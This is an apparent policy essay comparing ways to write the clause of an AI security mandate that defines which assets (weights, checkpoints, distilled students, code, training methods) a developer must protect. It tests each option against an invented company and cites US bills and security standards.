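A researcher who leaves a developer takes knowledge of its methods with them, and the law gives employers little power to prevent this. California, home to most American frontier developers, voids nearly all agreements not to work for a competitor. Under federal trade-secret law, a court can order someone not to disclose a secret, but it can't bar that person from taking a job, and it can't put conditions on the job merely because of what the person knows.

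The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce noncompete agreements helped Silicon Valley outgrow its rival around Boston, because engineers carried ideas from company to company. A mandate that tied researchers to their employers could slow the whole industry, including the safety work that spreads when researchers change jobs. It would also make it harder for them to resign in protest, one of the few ways people inside a laboratory can warn the public.

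The usual response is to pay departing staff to wait before joining a rival. Trading firms often keep them on salary for months while their knowledge goes out of date. If 40 people know a developer's most valuable methods, six of them leave each year, and each costs $1 million for a year of paid leave, the total is $6 million a year, compared with the $28 million that the training method alone saves on one run. The arrangement works only for a small group, and in California it would probably have to be voluntary unless the legislature changed the law. It also only delays a leak, though a year may be enough for a method that rivals would find in that time anyway.

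### Vague definitions

A law that punishes people has to make clear enough what it forbids, and "insights that materially improve AI systems" may not meet that standard. The training method clearly qualifies once the team has measured a saving of a fifth. But on the day someone first suggests it, nobody knows whether it works, so a researcher who mentions it to a friend that evening can't tell whether it is a protected asset. A trial may not settle the question either. The defence's figures from the Ding case suggest that the status of most of the documents was still in dispute after an 11-day trial, even though prosecutors had picked the documents themselves.

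Courts have tolerated broad wording when a law punishes only people who act knowingly. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court upheld the Espionage Act's ban on passing on information relating to "the national defense" because the Act required an intent to harm the United States or help a foreign country, so nobody could break it by innocent mistake. A security mandate could likewise reserve its penalties for developers that knowingly leave a covered insight unprotected. Companies also generally find it harder than individuals to challenge a civil rule as vague, because they can hire lawyers and ask the regulator what it means.

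Companies already routinely ask export control regulators for an official classification of their products. For a chip, the company submits a specification, but for an algorithmic insight it would have to write out the secret and send it to a government office, which would then have to guard it too.

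## Five ways to write the clause, tested on one developer

A drafter who wants to protect more than weights can list the extra assets, define them by the harm their theft would cause, or let a regulator sort them into classes. American lawmakers and security specialists have tried versions of all three. The easiest way to compare these approaches with narrower clauses is to apply each clause to the same company.

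Larkfield, an invented Californian developer, has trained a trillion-weight model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, at a cost of about $278 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Eleven assets are at stake:

- the final weights (2 TB)
- a checkpoint saved at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, 45% of the way through the run
- a snapshot saved at 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations, just before safety training
- a 4-bit copy that serves most customers
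- a separately stored adapter for legal work, which Larkfield offers to all its customers
- a $200,000 fine-tune that a hospital group runs in its own cloud account
- an in-house student with 80 billion weights, trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations for $6.9 million
- a student that a startup trained on answers it bought through Larkfield's API
- the training repository
- a document setting out the data mixture
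- an unpublished method known to ten researchers, which cut training compute by a tenth in small trials but which Larkfield has not yet used in a full run

All five clauses impose the same duty, to prevent unauthorised access, copying and alteration. They differ in what the duty applies to.

1. The weights clause covers "the weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations". SB 53 takes this approach.
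2. The derivatives clause adds "any copy, compression, fine-tune, merge or adapter made from those weights and controlled by the developer". This is SB 1047's approach, without its mistake about cheap fine-tunes.
3. The list clause covers "the model and all components used to develop or deploy it, including code, weights, methods, data and evaluation software".
4. The consequence clause covers "anything whose theft would materially help an adversary build or use a dangerous model".
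5. The class clause covers "any asset in a class set out in the schedule", with different controls for each class. Either a regulator writes the schedule, or the developer writes it and a regulator reviews it.

The table and the verdicts below are analysis, since no court or regulator has applied any of these clauses to such a case.

| Asset | Weights | Derivatives | List | Consequence | Classes (one possible schedule) |
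|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Class 1 |
| Checkpoint at 9 × 10²⁵ | No | No | Yes | Yes | Class 1 |
| Snapshot before safety training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Class 1 |
| 4-bit copy | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes | Class 1 |
| Adapter | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Class 2 |
| Hospital's fine-tune | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Class 1 |
| In-house student | No | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | Class 1 or 2 |
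| Startup's student | No | No | No | No | None |
| Training repository | No | No | Yes | Yes | Class 2 |
| Data-mixture document | No | No | Yes | Yes | Class 2 |
| Method known to ten people | No | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | Class 3 |

No clause covers the startup's student model, because Larkfield doesn't have it. A mandate can at most require Larkfield to watch for bulk collection of its model's answers.

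For a similar reason, it is unclear whether the first four clauses cover the hospital's fine-tune. The file contains nearly everything Larkfield's model can do, but it is stored in someone else's cloud account. Larkfield's contract lets it order the copy's deletion, which may or may not count as control. To settle the question, a drafter would have to write a clause that binds whoever holds the copy.

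### Weights, with and without derivatives

The weights clause clearly covers only two of the eleven assets. Its coverage of the 4-bit copy is uncertain because SB 53 defines weights as numbers adjusted through training, and rounding isn't training, though a court would probably still count the copy. Coverage of the adapter is also uncertain because, although its numbers came from training, an adapter isn't a model by itself. The derivatives clause resolves both doubts by naming compressed copies and adapters.

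It doesn't cover the checkpoint, though, because the checkpoint was saved before the covered model existed and so isn't derived from it. A thief who finished the run would pay about $153 million for the remaining operations and save $125 million. Extending the clause to every set of weights saved during a covered training run would close the gap.

Inspectors can easily check compliance with both clauses using training logs and a register of copies, though for the derivatives clause they also need records of each file's origin.

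Both are also easy to escape. Larkfield could train four models on different subjects with 5 × 10²⁵ operations each, and send each question to the most suitable one. The total compute would be the same, but no model would pass the threshold. This would probably work worse than a single large model, so few companies would do it just to avoid a security duty. Distillation is more tempting because companies already do it to save money. Larkfield's student cost 2.5% as much as its teacher, and neither clause covers the student.

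The words "controlled by the developer" are another weakness in the derivatives clause. Larkfield could move its fine-tunes to a subsidiary and argue that the subsidiary controls them. Adding "or its affiliates" would prevent that.

### The Pentagon's list

Congress has already enacted a long list of AI assets, for defence suppliers. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) is part of the annual defence policy act, which became law on 18 December 2025. It tells the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for AI systems that the department acquires. The framework must cover each system and "all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle", including:

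- source code
- numerical parameters, including model weights
- details of the methods and algorithms used to develop the system
- data used to develop it
- software for evaluating its trustworthiness

None of the state laws discussed earlier mentions evaluation software. It is worth guarding because someone who has a developer's tests can train a model to pass them, and someone who can alter the tests can make an unsafe model look safe.

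Section 1513 applies to any company whose contract with the department involves developing, deploying, storing or hosting such a system. Including storage and hosting is useful because a similar clause in a general mandate could bind the hospital's cloud provider directly. But if Larkfield sells nothing to the department, Section 1513 doesn't apply to it.

The section requires the department to write the framework and then put it into the defence procurement rules, but imposes no controls itself. Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, notes that the standards will become requirements for all relevant contracts. According to *CMMC for AI?* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, the department must also build them into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, its programme for checking contractors' security. The Act required the Secretary to send Congress a status update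 within 180 days, by mid-June 2026, but set no deadline for the framework.

The list is enormous if read literally. "Data used in the development" of Larkfield's model includes billions of public web pages, and its source code includes free software that anyone can download. Congress dealt with this by keeping the list broad and varying the duties, so a public web page and the final weights can both be on the list without needing the same protection. Security must be proportional to the national-security or foreign-policy risk if someone stole or tampered with the technology. The rules must, as far as practicable, be narrowly tailored to what each company does, and the Secretary must weigh the harm of slowing AI development. The strictest level must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the government computers used for work such as intelligence and weapons.

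When a general mandate copies this list, it is unclear whether two of Larkfield's assets are covered, because coverage depends on how Larkfield uses them rather than who holds them. The in-house student is a separate model, so it isn't obviously a component of its teacher. It would become a component of the deployed system if Larkfield had it draft the next few tokens for the teacher to check, which is a common way to speed up a large model. The list also covers methods *used* to develop a system, but Larkfield hasn't used its unpublished method yet. The method would probably qualify when the next training run began, after ten people had already known it for months.

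The same wording omits records of failed experiments, because Larkfield didn't use the ideas that failed. Section 1513 introduces its list with "including", so officials could stretch "associated components" to cover these records, but a company could reasonably object.

An inspector can check most of the list from files and access logs. Methods are harder to check because researchers can carry them in their heads. A defence supplier can narrow its duties by selling the department a separate model. The list then applies to that model's components, including any code it shares with the company's other products, but not to a newer and stronger model that the department hasn't bought.

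Other federal provisions are less useful as models for a clause. Section 1512 of the same act concerns the department's own AI systems and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, requires a policy on risks such as data poisoning, jailbreaks and unauthorised access. A later Senate bill, S. 4656, includes the theft of model weights in its definition of an incident at companies that supply the department with frontier models. Section 1513's list is much longer, so a contractor could have to guard code whose theft isn't an incident under that part of the definition.

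### Defining assets by what a thief gains

The U.S. *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (H.R. 3919) comes closest to a consequence test. Representative Darin LaHood and three colleagues from both parties introduced the bill in June 2025. It would have the NSA write an "AI Security Playbook" and send Congress a final report within 270 days.

The bill identifies what to protect in two steps. First, the NSA's Director decides which advanced AI would pose a grave national-security threat if someone stole it. The examples include systems that match human experts in biology, cyber offence, persuasion or AI research. Then the playbook identifies components or information that "would meaningfully contribute to progress" by an adversary trying to develop such AI. These include models, their key components, and "core insights" about training, inference and engineering.

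Under this test, an asset doesn't have to belong to a dangerous model. The ten researchers' method could qualify before Larkfield used it, because the test depends on what an adversary could do with it. The bill's definition of theft also includes "exploitation of public interfaces", which would probably cover large-scale distillation.

The bill's broad language is fairly harmless because the bill puts no duties on developers and states that the playbook's analysis of possible government involvement doesn't authorise regulation. If an NSA analyst overestimates the value of a data-mixture document, the playbook has an unnecessary page. But Larkfield could be fined for underestimating the document's value if the same test defined a binding duty.

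The Senate version, the U.S. Congress' *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), applies a similar test to a narrower set. The test is which elements of the "artificial intelligence supply chain" would help an adversary, and the bill defines that supply chain as models, computing environments, data, frameworks and other components "necessary for" training or running AI. The training repository easily meets this definition. A method that saves a tenth of the compute less clearly does, since Larkfield trained its model without it and it therefore can't be strictly necessary. Yet the bill's definition of theft specifically mentions "core algorithmic insights". The Senate version also covers sabotage, which the House bill's playbook doesn't mention.

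Neither bill had become law by early 2026, but Congress had enacted a related duty in the defence act. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) requires the NSA to publish and update guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by other nations.

If a legislature turned the House bill's test into a mandate, whether it covered several of Larkfield's assets would depend on the imagined thief. The adapter is useful only to a thief who already has the base model, and the student only if it has kept its teacher's dangerous skills. The method would save about $28 million on another run the size of Larkfield's if the results of the small trials hold at full scale. That would be a lot for a startup, but perhaps not for a state with a billion-dollar programme. Both bills define the threat as nation-states and other well-resourced groups, so an asset that would help only a poorly funded criminal gang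 might not be covered.

An inspector would find this test very hard to apply. To show that Larkfield had wrongly left something out, the inspector would need to know what an adversary already has, which may be classified, and then persuade a court that one more document would have made a material difference. Researchers' estimates of how fast training methods improve differ severalfold, so Larkfield could always find a qualified expert to testify that a given secret was worth little.

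Larkfield would struggle to escape the clause by reorganising its work, because the test depends on an asset's value and not its form. It could divide the repository into 200 parts and argue that none would help an adversary much, but the words "alone or in combination" would defeat that argument. The company would still have to judge every notebook and chat message against a standard it can't measure. Depending on how cautious its lawyer was, it would be told either to lock up everything or to wait until someone complained.

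### Sensitivity classes

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, wants frontier laboratories to be able to reach RAND's top security level for weights by 2028 or 2029. It works with security staff from the laboratories, government specialists and data-centre companies. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), summarises the sensitivity-level framework, or SenL, and leaves the detailed definitions to a separate document.

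SenL has five tiers, from ordinary corporate access at SenL-1 to custodians of model weights at SenL-5. The company assigns a tier to every position based on its access to "covered models" and critical infrastructure. Everyone fills in a background form modelled on the one for government security clearances, and the top two tiers add interviews with the employee and their referees. Staff at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts. Those at SenL-4 must also give notice of travel, and those at SenL-5 accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. Sensitive operations on weights need two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian. The company repeats background checks every 18 months at the bottom tier and every 13 months at the top. Because these intervals are similar, most of the extra cost of the higher tiers comes from deeper checks and closer monitoring.

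Luis Cosio, who co-wrote the standard, seems to describe the framework differently. Posting on the forum Hacker News as luiscosio, he says that a laboratory labels its *assets*, including weights, training data, evaluation sets and deployment settings, by sensitivity. The label determines who can open an asset, where it can run, and what logging and two-person rules apply.

The two descriptions are compatible, since a label on a file can determine which tier someone needs to open it. But it matters which one a mandate starts from. Labels on files work for the 4-bit copy and the repository, but they do little to protect the ten researchers' method, which may not be in any single file, so the rule has to apply to the ten people. If tiers depend only on access to models and infrastructure, as the standard's summary suggests, a theorist with no access to weights could be in a low tier and still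 know Larkfield's most valuable secret. A mandate based on SenL should therefore also count access to protected know-how when assigning tiers.

The standard lets each company decide which models are "covered". Its list of critical assets includes model inputs and outputs, as well as research and software that could help an adversary develop comparable models. The company's own security chief or site manager certifies its secure facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. This discretion is reasonable in a voluntary standard, whose users presumably want to be secure. Under a mandate, it would let Larkfield avoid strict controls by putting an asset that needs them in a class with weaker ones.

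A regulator that writes the schedule itself removes that temptation, but it might know too little to write a good one. Review is a compromise: Larkfield proposes the classes and the regulator can change them. Inspectors could also check a random sample of files. If Larkfield had put 10% of its files in too low a class, checking 30 would give inspectors a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake. Sampling would probably miss a single misclassified file among thousands, so inspectors should check every complete set of weights.

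Either version needs competent reviewers, who are in short supply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework OpenAI proposed to policymakers for containing much less about measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessor institutions than about overriding state laws. The paper concludes that most of what such a regime needs to work doesn't exist yet. A class clause depends on those missing parts more than a weights clause does.

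Staff vetting is another limit. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are enough against the most capable states, and think companies may need the government's help. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the kinds of support offered to AI companies that choose to take part.

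### How the clauses compare

| Clause (verdicts are analysis) | Assets clearly covered | Inspection | Ease of escape | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 of 11 | Easy | Easy, through distillation | Low |
| Derivatives | 4 of 11 | Easy, with records of origin | Easy, through distillation | Low |
| List | 7 of 11 | Good for files, poor for methods | Moderate | High unless a regulator tailors it |
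| Consequence | 6 of 11 | Very hard | Hard to restructure around, easy to dispute | High and unpredictable |
| Classes, regulator's schedule | Up to 10 of 11 | Good once the schedule exists | Hard | High at first, then moderate |
| Classes, developer's schedule under review | Up to 10 of 11 | Depends on the reviewer | Easy if review is weak | Moderate |

The consequence clause covers fewer assets than the list clause, even though it seems to cover everything. A list can name the adapter, but anyone applying a consequence test must first decide who might steal it and what else they have. Consequence works better as the standard a regulator uses to decide what goes on the list. The regulator then makes the hard judgement once, with access to intelligence, and the developer only has to read the list.

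The score of "up to 10" makes the class clause look stronger than it is, because it comes from a schedule written with Larkfield's assets in mind. The clause alone doesn't guarantee that any of those assets are covered. A regulator with no staff, or one captured by the industry, could publish a schedule that lists only final weights.

If a legislature has no such regulator and doesn't expect one soon, the derivatives clause is the best starting point, provided it also covers every checkpoint from the training run and any student model that keeps dangerous capabilities. It leaves out code and know-how, but inspectors could enforce most of it immediately. With a competent regulator, the class clause is better. The list clause is a reasonable choice for government contracts, where the buyer can negotiate the details and refuse to buy from a company that won't accept them.

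### One definition with different standards

Which assets a mandate covers and how strongly it protects them are separate decisions. RAND's insight levels already assume that a company can guard weights and know-how to different standards. A statute could define a protected asset broadly, then require for each asset "the controls that the schedule assigns to its class".

For Larkfield, the schedule might look like this:

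| Class | Larkfield's assets | Main controls | What an inspector checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Complete dangerous models | Final weights, checkpoint, snapshot, 4-bit copy, hospital's fine-tune | Isolated servers, a cap on outgoing data, two people to approve each copy | Register of copies, compared with a scan of storage |
| 2: Development files and partial models | Repository, data-mixture document, adapter | Encryption, access by need, alerts for bulk downloads | Access lists and logs |
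| 3: Know-how | The ten researchers' method | Named holders, confidentiality agreements, exit interviews | List of holders, without the secret itself |

The class numbers don't rank the assets by value. The method could be worth more than the whole repository, but an isolated server can't protect it because ten people remember it.

Limits on outgoing data show why one standard won't suit every asset. The SL5 standard physically limits how much data can leave the systems that hold weights, but doesn't specify the figure. Suppose Larkfield sets the limit at about 127 kilobits per second, so that the 0.5 TB compressed copy would take a year to leave. The 160 GB student would then take 117 days, the adapter 35 hours and the repository 42 minutes. A limit low enough to protect the repository would make ordinary work impossible, so the files in class 2 need controls on who can open them.

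The student's class depends on what it can do. If tests show it has kept its teacher's skill at cyberattacks, it belongs in class 1, even though its training used only 5% of the threshold compute. If it hasn't, class 2 is enough. To keep developers from skipping the tests, the schedule could put every student of a covered model in class 1 until its developer shows that the student belongs in a different class.

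The hospital's fine-tune is in class 1 because it is a complete copy, so if the hospital's cloud account couldn't meet the standard, Larkfield would have to host the model itself.

Class 3 has to avoid the problem of a written list of secrets. Larkfield could register the method under a code name, with the ten holders' names and a date. It could also seal a full description in its own safe and give the regulator only a hash, a short string calculated from the text. If Larkfield first adds random characters to the description so that a rival can't test guesses, nobody could realistically work out the method from the hash. In a later dispute, Larkfield would open the sealed description, and a judge could check it against the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it.

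### Changing the schedule without a new law

American law already protects dangerous pathogens in roughly this way. Congress set the criteria, such as how severe and contagious a disease is. The Department of Health and Human Services keeps the list of "select agents" and must review it at least every two years. Laboratories have to register and secure everything on the list, but the strictest rules apply only to a "Tier 1" group that includes Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The department can also exempt weakened strains, much as an AI regulator might exempt a student model that lacks its teacher's dangerous skills.

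An AI statute could divide the work similarly. Congress would set the purpose, the criteria for each class and a minimum. The minimum might be that the complete weights of a covered model could not drop below class 1 while they remain unpublished. The regulator would maintain the schedule of assets, thresholds and controls. The minimum would stop a weak regulator from emptying the schedule, and an ambitious regulator could add only assets that meet the criteria, which would rule out machine learning textbooks.

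The statute has to grant this power explicitly. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, but the Court accepted that Congress can expressly let an agency define a term. A clause that protects "sensitive artifacts" without saying who defines them would invite a lawsuit. It would be much safer to write "sensitive artifacts, as the Secretary defines them by regulation under the criteria in this section."

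The power should work in both directions, unlike the one in the July FRONTIER Act, which can raise the compute threshold but not lower it. An annual review of what smaller models can do would be more reliable than a formula that lowers the threshold automatically as methods improve, because nobody knows the rate of improvement well enough. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a 10²⁶ threshold should fall to about 3.5 × 10²⁵ after a year. Across the published confidence interval for that rate, the new threshold could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 5.6 × 10²⁵.

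Ordinary rulemaking can take a year or more, which is a long time in AI. In an emergency, drug law lets the Attorney General put a new drug under the strictest controls for two years while officials complete the normal process. An AI regulator could have a similar power to add an asset for, say, six months. If tests in March showed that 80-billion-weight students could run serious cyberattacks, the regulator could move them to class 1 in April and hold the public consultation afterwards.

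Public consultation, however, could reveal the secrets the clause is meant to protect. From a proposal to protect "methods that schedule the data mixture in three stages", rivals would learn what to try. The public schedule should therefore use broad categories, such as "unpublished training methods that reduce compute by more than 5%". The regulator could apply a category to a particular method through a confidential order, which the developer could challenge before a judge in private.

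The schedule also needs rules for removing assets or moving them down a class. If a university published the ten researchers' method, Larkfield would gain nothing by continuing to monitor who knew it, and the class 3 duty should end that day. If someone released an open-weight model that matched the student in every dangerous skill, the student could move down a class. Without such rules, the schedule would keep growing, and Larkfield's security team would spend time guarding things anyone could download.
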